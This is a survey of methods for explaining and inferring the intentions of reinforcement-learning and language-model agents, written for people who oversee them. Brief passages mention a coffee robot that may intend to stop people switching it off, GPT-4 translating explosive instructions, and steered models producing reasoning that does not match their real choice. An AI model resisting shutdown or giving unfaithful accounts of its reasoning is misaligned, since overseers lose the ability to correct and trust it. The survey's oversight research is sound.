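An alternative path can make a bad action look safe, as a Q-value can, because the agent returns to its normal policy after one step. For example, a clip of a robot edging into the road and then reversing doesn't show what would happen if an operator drove it across.

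A designer can also change the situation instead of the action. The procedure in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* pauses the agent at a random moment, lets a second policy steer it into a situation it seldom reaches, then returns control and records what it does. Steering the agent there, instead of placing it there, ensures that the agent could reach the situation.

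The user study took place in a grid world with four rooms. The agent had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten clips, then picked the agent's real behaviour from three videos for each of ten situations in the unfamiliar room. Those who had seen the agent in varied places were right 36% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had seen its lowest-entropy states and 4% for those who had seen random runs. Each group had only ten people.

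Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so people learned very little from the varied clips and were misled by the others. One of the wrong videos always showed the agent succeeding, and people who had seen only successful runs probably chose it. In a second task, 57 other participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from different rooms. They were right 63% to 69% of the time, with no significant difference between the three kinds of clip.

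This method suits an agent that will start from new places in an otherwise familiar world. It would not help if the world worked differently, for example if ice made a robot's wheels slip everywhere.

### Which parts of the image influenced the action

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced an agent's action. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues added such maps to video summaries of Pacman agents. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the neural network. At each layer, it divides the value among the inputs according to how much each contributed, until every pixel has a share. If the Q-value is 10, the shares add up to 10. In the video, the pixels with the largest shares are green.

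Huber and colleagues' agents chose an action only once every four frames, so the maps changed abruptly. After people in a pilot study complained about flickering, the researchers blended each map into the next.

The main study had 133 participants and three agents that had learned to value different things. One, for instance, earned rewards only for eating power pills. Each participant saw either random clips or clips of important states, with or without maps. Participants described each agent's strategy, selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, and picked the better player from each pair of agents.

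| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Important states | Important states with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Average score for selecting objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |

Without maps, important states led to significantly better results on both tasks (p = 0.014 for choosing the agent and p = 0.008 for selecting objects). With maps, the advantage was significant only for selecting objects.

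Adding maps did not significantly improve either result. The largest gain was when people used random clips to choose between agents, where accuracy rose from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). Maps may have improved the written descriptions of strategy when people saw important states (p = 0.088), mostly because more people noticed that the agents paid attention to the area right around Pacman.

The maps probably helped so little because they don't show how an object influenced the action. A ghost may be highlighted in green whether Pacman is running away from it or chasing it. Maps seem more useful to a developer with a specific suspicion, such as that a driving agent reacts to a shadow instead of the car casting it. They suit agents that take images as input. A green overlay doesn't work for some colour-blind viewers, so Huber and colleagues had to leave them out of the study.

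### Which part of the reward favoured the action

*Reward decomposition* shows what the agent expects to gain or lose from each action, divided by type of reward. During training, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type, and it chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Suppose a delivery robot at a crossing has separate Q-values for finishing the delivery, avoiding collisions and saving its battery.

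| Action | Delivery | Collisions | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Cross now | 9 | −8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Use the footbridge | 4 | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 |

The robot waits because waiting scores 3.5 points higher than crossing now. It loses 3 points for a slower delivery and 0.5 for battery use, but gains 7 for lower collision risk.

A second robot might also score crossing at 0.5, but with −1 for collisions and −7.5 for battery because of a high kerb. In a clip, the two robots would behave identically. The table shows that the second one is waiting because of the kerb and rates the traffic as almost no danger, so it might drive in front of a car at a crossing with a lowered kerb.

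Septon and colleagues tested whether such a breakdown, shown as coloured bars, helps people work out what an agent values. In one study, participants judged driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. In another, they judged Pacman agents that preferred normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts, which Pacman can eat. Each participant saw either important states or states the agent often encountered, with or without the bars.

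The bars helped people identify the agents' priorities in both studies. Showing important states helped only in Pacman, and less than the bars did. When two agents' priorities were nearly the same, people did best when they saw both the bars and the important states. Because the bars change from state to state, people who saw them got still images, while the others watched short videos, so it is hard to tell exactly how much of the difference came from the bars.

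Amitai and colleagues combined the bars with COViz to show both the rewards the agent expected from two actions and the paths that would follow. In two studies, participants who saw both explanations were better at ranking driving agents' priorities than those who saw only one. The bars give the agent's reasons as numbers, which can be hard to picture. The paths show the consequences of each action, but not which of them affect the agent's reward. Both studies used the same highway simulator, so the benefit may not carry over to other tasks.

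Unlike a saliency map, the breakdown is part of the calculation that chooses the action. But a developer has to plan for it before training, and an existing agent with a single Q-value per action would need retraining. Septon and colleagues checked that a driving agent trained this way learned about as well as an ordinary one.

The bars also depend on how the developer divides the reward. The driving agents lost points for crashing, but only the three positive rewards had their own bars, so a viewer could not directly see how much an agent was avoiding a crash. A tall bar also may not mean that the agent values each item highly. In Pacman, a normal pill earns less than any other item, but there are so many that an agent with no special weighting concentrates on them.

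### A description in words

Even with bars and maps, a viewer sees only a few states and has to find the pattern herself. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *From Actions to Words*, have a language model look for patterns across many runs. Their system, SySLLM, works in two stages:

1. Run the agent for many episodes. At each step, a program turns what the agent observes and does into a sentence, and records it with the reward so far.
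2. Give the whole record to a language model with a description of the task, an explanation of how to read the record, and instructions to write a short summary of the agent's policy.

The language model needs no extra training. Admoni and colleagues tried the system on seven agents in five small grid worlds where agents find keys, open doors and reach goals, and also in Crafter, a more complex survival game.

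The system's descriptions included most of the main points in summaries by reinforcement learning experts, such as which goals an agent preferred, how it explored, and where an undertrained agent behaved badly. The descriptions rarely included claims that the evidence did not support.

In a study with 200 people, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips. Preference is weak evidence of understanding, but participants who had to identify an agent from its summary did at least as well with text as with clips.

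The text can include only what the first stage records. If the sentences about a delivery robot leave out the colour of the traffic light, the summary can't show that the robot ignores red lights. The language model receives only observations, actions and rewards, not the agent's Q-values, so it can report that an agent always goes round water but can only guess why. A careful designer would ask for behaviour and reasons separately, and use an ordinary program for any counting.

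Text is most useful when a pattern spans many episodes and the situation is easy to describe. Clips are better for showing how smoothly a robot moves or how close it comes to a pedestrian.

When an agent controls many units at once, viewers watching clips lose track of what matters. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses a graph instead. In a strategy game, experts first choose quantities that people understand, such as the number of workers or enemy barracks. A statistical model then estimates how a change in one quantity affects another when the rest stay the same, and the graph shows an arrow wherever the effect is clearly different from zero. In a small qualitative study, experts found it useful for examining the agent's overall strategy.

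### Finding the decisions in a long log

Language-model agents already write text as they work, often far more than anyone can read. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a researcher who asks an agent to investigate a question overnight. By morning, the agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers. Those two decisions could change the conclusion, but they are hard to find in hours of output.

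Atlas displays the run as a tree. Each node has a card stating what the agent did and why, how the step relates to the goal, and what it produced. Branches show the options the agent pursued, postponed or rejected.

Suh and colleagues had 14 researchers each review two runs on topics of their own, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat log and file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, reports and other items. The chat log contained the same rejected and postponed options as the tree, and participants could ask the agent to summarise anything. But they had to know what to ask for, and often did not notice these options in the log.

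Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for understanding the agent's decisions, compared with 3.8 for the chat log (p = 0.0002). Thirteen of the 14 also reported a lower workload with Atlas. Eight treated the paths not taken as a list of ideas to return to, and one planned follow-up experiments on hypotheses the agent had proposed but not tested. Some found Atlas and the chat log equally useful for judging whether the findings answered the research question or contradicted each other.

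These are participants' own ratings. The study did not test whether participants correctly identified the decisions that had shaped the results. The reasons on the cards come from the agent's record of its own work, so they can be false even when the tree is clear.

A simpler option is to have a language model fill in a form about each run. *GenMem* (2026), which stores summaries of earlier runs for an agent to reuse, gives a prompt whose output would also suit human readers. The model must list numbered steps, the steps that most affected the answer, the evidence visible in the log, and the likely point of failure if the answer was wrong. It must not invent tools, sources or calculations. If the log contains only a final answer, the model must label the run "low-evidence" instead of making up a procedure.

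Such a form can keep a model from making some things up, but a model that only reads the log will still often pick the wrong step, as on the Who&When benchmark. A model summarizing a single run can also mistake bad luck for a bad decision. In *Lessons from Luck* (2026), language models wrote lessons about runs in which an agent had chosen a good tool but failed by chance. Other models read the lessons before choosing a tool for the next run. They picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run. Every model choosing a tool also had the same log of past results, which showed that the first tool was still better.

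The readers in that experiment were models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. Even so, a summary that labels a choice a mistake should include how often the same choice has worked.

### Whether human and machine readers agree

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, compared human and machine readings of logs. The logs contained about 4,800 messages from more than 50 hours in which one scientist worked with a team of agents, directing X-ray measurements of thin films. A language model reconstructed chains of events from the logs, including who had an idea, who approved it, which code change carried it out, and what resulted.

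A human annotator and two models from a different company then checked samples of these chains. A chain passed only if every link was right, including who deserved credit for each step. Two groups of chains were about changes that Luthra and colleagues considered key. In the first, the team began using two signals instead of one to steer the measurements. In the second, it switched from looking for the strongest signal to tracing the edge of a region.

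| Type of chain | Number checked | Accepted by the human | Accepted by each model | Same verdict from the human and each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First key change | 18 | 12 | 17 and 15 | 13 and 9 |
| Second key change | 6 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 4 |
| Other decisions | 13 | 8 | 12 and 12 | 7 and 7 |
| Corrections of errors | 21 | 18 | 19 and 17 | 16 and 16 |

All three readers accepted most of the chains, but the human and the models disagreed about which ones were wrong. For the second key change, the human and each model rejected one chain, but not the same one. Across all 58 chains, the human agreed with one model on 40 and with the other on 36. If each reader had rejected as many chains as it did but picked them at random, the human would have agreed with the models on about 40 and 38.

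The samples are small and only one person checked the chains, so another annotator might have agreed with the models more often. People also disagree about such logs. When two annotators labelled 60 messages as ideas, decisions, findings and so on, their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model agreed with each of them about as much, at 0.44 and 0.48.

Luthra and colleagues chose the two key changes themselves. The readers judged whether the account of each change was correct but weren't asked to pick the decisive changes from the whole log, so we still don't know how far people and models would agree on that choice. Luthra and colleagues base their conclusions on totals over many chains, which changed little when they counted only the chains both models had accepted. Someone investigating a single decision can't rely on totals and so needs links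 to the original messages and code changes.

She may also need to see the results. In one session, the scientist set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. A summary of the log at that point could have reported the setting accurately, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still falling on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then found and fixed the fault in the code.

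## Find out what the agent intends

Someone working beside an agent needs to know what it is about to do and why, but a log only records what it has done. For example, a delivery robot heading for the north entrance may be going to a customer or to the charging point beside the door. An agent trained by reward has no written plan to look up. The methods for finding out what it intends need different kinds of access and reveal different kinds of intention.

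| Method | What it needs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Record the agent's expectations as it learns | Control of the training | Expected outcomes |
| Guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes course | A way to alter the situation | Goals, including intermediate ones |
| Build a graph of observed behaviour | Recordings and a list of possible goals | Which of those goals the agent is likely to achieve |
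| Train a separate predictor | Many recordings | The next few actions |
| Read the network's internal activity | Access to the network, and recordings | Planned actions |

### Record expectations during training

A Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show where the expected reward will come from. Suppose a robot in a corridor can go forward to a junction and then turn left to room A or right to room B. It earns a reward of 10 for handing over its parcel in either room. The reward comes two steps after the robot goes forward, so with a discount factor of 0.9, going forward has a Q-value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, whichever room the robot is heading for.

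Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, keep the missing information by learning a table, H(s, a), alongside each Q-value. The table has an entry for every state and action that could follow. Each entry is the number of times the agent expects to take that action in that state, with later occasions counting for less. If the robot expects to visit room A, the table for going forward contains:

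- 1 for going forward in the corridor
- 0.9 for turning left at the junction
- 0.81 for handing over the parcel in room A
- 0 everywhere else.

If it expects to visit room B, the 0.9 and 0.81 are in the entries for turning right and for room B.

The table's update rule copies the one for Q-learning, a standard training method. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the program makes two updates:

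Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the old estimate. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere.

Multiplying every entry of H by the reward for that state and action, then adding up the results, gives the Q-value. For the robot, this is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If all the tables and Q-values start at zero, this sum and the Q-value start out equal. If they are equal before an update, multiplying the update for H by the rewards turns 1(s, a) into r and H(s′, a\*) into Q(s′, a\*), which gives the update for Q, so they stay equal throughout training. Recording H doesn't change what the agent learns, because the update for Q never uses it.

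### Why Q-values are not enough afterwards

Yau and colleagues also prove that no general method can recover these expectations from the Q-values after training. Their counterexample is similar to the two-room example, where turning left and turning right at the junction both have a Q-value of 9. A robot that expects to visit room A can therefore have exactly the same Q-values as one that expects to visit room B. A method that uses only the Q-values gives the same answer for both robots, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

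The proof assumes that more than one policy is optimal. If the reward in room B were only 9, turning left would have a value of 9 and turning right 8.1, and anyone with a map could follow the higher values to room A. The proof also doesn't rule out watching the agent, running it in a simulator or examining its network, so it is narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. But equally good policies do occur in practice. In a task where a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger, the tables for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good.

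### What the agent expects may not happen

Running a simulator forward shows only what the agent will do, while the table shows what it learned to expect, which may be wrong. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The poorly trained agent stopped taking cards too early, and its table showed that this was because it overestimated the chance of going over 21.

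The two can also differ when the agent sees the world less precisely than the simulator does. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the same start always leads to the same run. But the agent received only coarse measurements, so its table spread the expected future over many states. An accurate simulation is the better choice for an operator who wants to know where a robot will go, while the table would be more useful to a developer who wants to know why the robot avoids a safe street.

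Subtracting one action's table from another's shows which expected future events differ between the two actions. In one case from the taxi task, this showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. Combining the tables with reward decomposition can also show where a robot's predicted point losses occur and whether they come from a collision or battery use.

The main drawback is the size of the record. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, or 3,000 combinations, so a full record needs 3,000 tables of 3,000 entries each. A neural network can estimate the tables instead, but the proof no longer holds because the network starts with random weights, and Yau and colleagues warn that people could be told the wrong intention as a result. They suggest recording a few concepts that people understand instead of every state. For a delivery robot, these might be "waiting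 at a crossing" and "battery nearly empty".

A single table also doesn't show when something will happen. *Temporal Policy Decomposition* addresses this by learning a separate expected outcome for each future time step, up to a chosen limit. The method also works for actions the agent would not choose (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, 2025). An operator could then compare the robot's expected arrival times at a crossing by two different routes.

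### Separate intended outcomes from side effects

An agent may expect an outcome without intending it. A robot that takes a flooded path may expect to splash people, but that isn't why it takes that path. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a causal definition of intention that separates intended outcomes from those the agent only expects. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action at least as good for the agent.

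In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, so he would no longer want to start the fire. He therefore intends to get the payout. If something else were certain to destroy the car, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he foresees the destruction of the car but doesn't intend it.

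The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed in the circumstances W]

U is the agent's total utility, meaning how good the result is for the agent. The right-hand side is the utility the alternative would achieve if the outcomes in Y were the same as under π. Both Y and W must be as small as the inequality allows.

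Y can contain several outcomes because an agent may act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the inequality holds without that outcome, so she didn't intend it. Restricting the circumstances excludes outcomes that happen by luck. A video app may profit when a user falls asleep with it running, but its recommendation algorithm didn't intend the user to fall asleep if that would have happened whatever it showed.

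The definition also covers intermediate goals. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if someone guaranteed the beans. For the same reason, it may intend to stop people from switching it off before the coffee is ready. The definition may therefore offer a way to identify sub-goals, a task for which Gyevnar and Towers knew of no objective method.

People affected by an agent still need to know about its side effects. A robot may intend only to deliver a parcel but expect to block a wheelchair ramp while doing so. Some legal definitions count almost certain side effects as indirectly intended, a category Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out. A supervisor would want a record of both the outcomes the agent intends and the others it expects.

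### Test an intention by guaranteeing the outcome

The definition leads to a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. An operator guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. For example, the operator could tell the robot heading for the north entrance that someone else has already delivered its parcel. If the robot turns back, it was probably going there to deliver, but if it carries on, it may be going there to charge.

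Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents in CoinRun, a platform game. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin right in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent trained with coins in many places. When the coin was right in front of this second agent, it no longer headed for the end, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

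The test matches the definition exactly only if the agent always finds the best policy after a change and switches only when switching is strictly better. Real agents often don't meet these conditions. A robot going to the entrance to make a delivery might keep going after the delivery is cancelled because nobody trained it to respond to cancellations. A change of course is therefore easier to interpret than no change. Checking every possible combination of reasons is also impractical.

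Language models raise another problem, because the sentence that guarantees an outcome may also give the model new information. In one demonstration, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help.

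But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." If we apply the test mechanically, it implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model realise what the instructions were for, or changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm.

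A control can help detect this kind of error. GPT-4 was instructed to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. This suggests it stopped because the user had said "banana", not because they had named a fruit. Each result came from a single conversation, and a real test would need many repetitions because a model's answers vary.

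### Infer goals from recorded behaviour

A company that buys an agent may have no access to its training, rewards or network. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, need only recordings of what the agent did and what happened next. Their method works as follows:

1. Describe each recorded state in terms that people understand, such as "carrying a parcel" or "next to the lift". States with the same description become one point in a graph.
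2. Count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and which state follows.
3. List the goals the agent might have, which the method calls *desires*. Each consists of a set of states and the action that would achieve the goal there, such as handing over the parcel at the customer's door.
4. For each state, calculate the probability that the agent will go on to achieve each goal. The program starts from the states where the agent can achieve the goal and works backwards.

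Suppose a robot with a parcel goes to the lobby 90% of the time and to the charger 10%. It delivers the parcel in 80% of the cases where it goes to the lobby and 50% of the cases where it goes to the charger. Its overall probability of delivering the parcel is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.

A person then chooses a *commitment threshold*, the lowest probability at which the program will attribute an intention to the agent. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would report that this robot intends to deliver. The program can also explain an action by showing how much it raises the probability of achieving the goal, and can show the most promising path from the current state.

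The method has two measures of quality. *Coverage*, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call interpretability, is the share of time the agent spends in states where the program attributes at least one intention to it. *Reliability* is the average probability, over those states, that the agent will achieve the goal.

Suppose an agent spends 50% of its time in states where the probability is 0.9, 30% where it is 0.6, and 20% where it is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, coverage is 80% and reliability is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.8, or about 79%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases reliability to 90% but reduces coverage to 50%.

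The experiments used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. For each agent, the researchers built graphs from 1,500 games and proposed goals such as adding an onion to a pot or serving soup. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, the graph for one trained agent had 77% coverage and 91% reliability. Its partner couldn't reach the pots or the serving counter, so none of the proposed goals explained the partner's actions. The researchers would have had to propose another goal, such as passing onions across the counter.

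Both measures, reliability and coverage, are necessary because an agent that acted at random also had high reliability. In a few states, random moves were likely to complete a task. But in the simplest kitchen, the agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states, so its coverage was tiny.

This result also shows how the method differs from the causal definition. The graph shows what will probably happen, which need not be why the agent acts. If someone listed "splash a pedestrian" as a possible goal, a robot that regularly drove through puddles could appear to intend it. Reliability is calculated from the same graph, so the figures can be misleading if the graph leaves out something important. Comparing the graph's predictions with new recordings would be a better test.

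Developers can still learn from stretches where the program attributes no intention to the agent. In one game, the program could not explain 80 consecutive steps. The agent turned out to be waiting for its partner to pass a plate. Later, it stood holding soup next to the serving counter but kept trying to interact with an onion in front of it. The recordings contained no such state, and the researchers suspect that the agent had never encountered it in training either.

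### Predict the agent's next actions for a partner

A person working with an agent on a fast task has no time to study a graph. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate neural network to predict an Overcooked agent's next three actions and displayed them as arrows and icons on the screen. These predictions cover only part of the agent's plan, so the person still has to guess its goal.

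The predictor uses the previous ten steps of a game to predict each of the next three actions. It learned from recordings of the agent playing with a copy of itself and with other programs, some deliberately less skilled. It needs no access to the agent's network.

In the study, 87 people played with two AI partners in five kitchens. One partner had trained only with itself and was strong but uncooperative. The other had trained with varied partners and adapted better. One group of participants saw the predictions, another saw random predictions, and a third saw none. Each person played ten 80-second games. The researchers removed the broken games and analysed the remaining 860.

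In four of the five kitchens, people who saw the real predictions scored significantly higher than those who saw none. Random predictions gave no such benefit, so arrows on the screen weren't enough by themselves to raise scores. In the fifth kitchen, one player could fill the pots while the other served, and their paths hardly crossed. Most teams divided the work this way without help.

When the agents played with people, the predictor got 60% to 87% of individual actions right. It was usually less accurate than when they played with other programs, probably because people behave in more varied ways. More accurate predictions did not always help more. In the kitchen where predictions made no difference, they were 78% accurate for one partner and 83% for the other, while in one of the kitchens where they helped, they were only 60% accurate for the uncooperative partner. Predictions seem to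 help most when people could reasonably expect different things from the agent, such as taking either of two routes round a counter.

In the four kitchens where scores improved, participants who saw the real predictions reported that they could better predict their partner's intentions. They rated the teamwork as more efficient than people who saw random predictions did, but not significantly more efficient than people who saw no predictions did. Those who saw random predictions typically still gave the predictor 3 or 4 out of 7. Users may therefore not clearly report that a predictor is useless, so its accuracy needs checking separately.

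The game ran at five steps a second, so three actions covered only 0.6 seconds. That is enough to avoid a collision in a small kitchen, but an operator responsible for 20 delivery robots would need much more warning. Wang and colleagues suggest predicting the agent's current goal in future work. A physical robot's movement can also make its goal easier to guess.

Another way to predict what an agent will do is to run it inside a learned model of its surroundings. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) points out that this model must produce the same kind of input the agent normally receives. That may be impractical for a self-driving car, because the model would have to predict the car's camera images. The alternative is to use information from inside the agent.

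### Read a plan from the network's internal activity

Some networks form plans even though nobody programmed them to. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to plan ahead.

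The researchers used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The training labels came from what the agent did later in 3,000 recorded games. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed the plan and the probes were only reading it.

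The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a path that would not work. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the arrows became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent kept planning during those steps.

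A probe can find information that the network holds but doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the plan changed what the agent did. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's internal numbers to represent the long route. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random alterations of similar size. Changing the route of a box was harder. It worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations.

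Such plans may not cover the whole route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network that failed on a 40-by-40 board because its plan faded and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Even a perfect probe would show only the beginning of the route in such a case.

Language models' plans are harder to read. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids described in text. They trained small networks to decode the model's map of the grid and its next ten actions.

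After the model had finished reasoning, the best decoder predicted its next action correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best success rate for predicting all of the first five actions was only 7%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Decoders predicted longer plans more accurately before the model began to reason, and the next action more accurately afterwards.

The decoded map can help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct in the decoded one. Some of these matches must be chance, because there are only four possible moves, but they suggest that the model was often heading for the right goal with an inaccurate map. A supervisor would then correct the mistakes by giving the model better information about its surroundings, rather than a new instruction about the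 goal.

Arghal and colleagues could not show that the model used the information they decoded the way the Sokoban agent did. Altering a single layer at the places where they had read the information did not change the model's actions. Altering every layer at once did, but only at certain positions in the text.

The causal evidence is stronger for a simpler choice, whether to use a tool such as a search function to answer a request. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in two small reasoning models. More than 90% of the time, a linear probe could rank a request that would lead to a tool call above one that wouldn't, before the model had written any reasoning. This alone doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because some requests obviously need a tool and the probe might only be detecting that.

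The researchers therefore calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of case, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the set of requests and whether they added or subtracted the difference. Adding a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task instead reversed none.

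The written reasoning often changed to fit the reversed choice. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool controlled the volume. The model normally responded that it couldn't play music. After the alteration, it produced reasoning for why setting the volume to 100 was the correct response. This is one reason to test whether a model's stated plan matches what it does.

A monitor could use such a probe to warn a supervisor before the model starts to write, but the early reading can change as the model reasons. It agreed with the reading at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, and that later reading matched the model's actual choice almost perfectly. If the tool can do something irreversible, such as send a payment, the monitor should check again just before the call.

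## Show intent through movement and visual signals

A delivery robot can reveal its goal to pedestrians through its movement, without extra equipment, if it accounts for observers when planning its path. Where movement isn't clear enough, designers can add lights, sounds, projected arrows or images in a headset.

### Predictable and legible movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. Movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and confidently.

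Suppose two cups are close together on a table, A on the right and B on the left, and a robot reaches for A. The predictable movement is a straight line. But for most of the way, a straight line to A looks almost the same as a straight line to B, so an onlooker can't tell which cup the robot is reaching for until its hand has nearly arrived. If the hand swings out to the right first, the onlooker can rule out B almost at once. But someone who had asked for cup A would wonder why the robot was taking a detour.

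The predictable path is the most likely one given the goal, while the legible path makes the true goal most likely given the path. The two paths are the same when only one goal could explain the movement. If the cups were at opposite ends of the table, a straight reach would be both predictable and legible.

### A model of the observer

To plan a legible path, the robot has to estimate what an onlooker will infer from each part of it. Dragan and colleagues assume that she expects the robot to be efficient. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and she considers costlier paths exponentially less likely. After the hand has moved from the start S to a point Q, the probability she gives to goal G is

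P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand, and C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far. V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching the goal from Q and from the start. V is a cost here, not an expected return. The formula measures how much extra cost the robot would have incurred by going through Q if G were its goal.

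Suppose the minimum cost of reaching either cup from the start is 10, and the cups seem equally likely at first. The hand makes a movement with a cost of 3, after which the remaining cost is 7 to A and 9 to B. The total for A is 10, which equals the minimum, so A gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. The total for B is 12, which is 2 above the minimum, so B gets a weight of exp(−2), or about 0.135. The probability of A is 1 / 1.135, or about 0.88.

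Suppose the hand swings out to the right instead. This movement has a cost of 4, and the remaining cost is 7.5 to A and 11 to B. The total cost of reaching A rises from 10 to 11.5, but the probability that A is the goal rises to 0.97.

The legibility score averages this probability over the whole path, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

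The weight f(t) can be the time remaining. With three moments weighted 3, 2 and 1, a straight reach that gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.60. A curved reach that gives 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 scores 0.81. The planning program starts from the most predictable path and adjusts it repeatedly to raise the score. The path swings away from the other cup because that raises the score, even though the robot has no explicit instruction to exaggerate.

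### What people made of the movements

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes an experiment with 432 people recruited online. They watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Some knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated how well the actual path matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

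The predictable path matched expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The legible path scored higher on a measure that rewarded early correct guesses, at 6.75 against 5.73 (p = 0.019). Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both effects were small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in the answers.

The theory failed in one case, when people did not find HERB's straight reach more predictable than its curved one. When the researchers asked five other people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different path. One thought HERB's large hand would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. If a robot is programmed as though everyone expects the shortest path, it may therefore exaggerate its movements relative to a path nobody expects.

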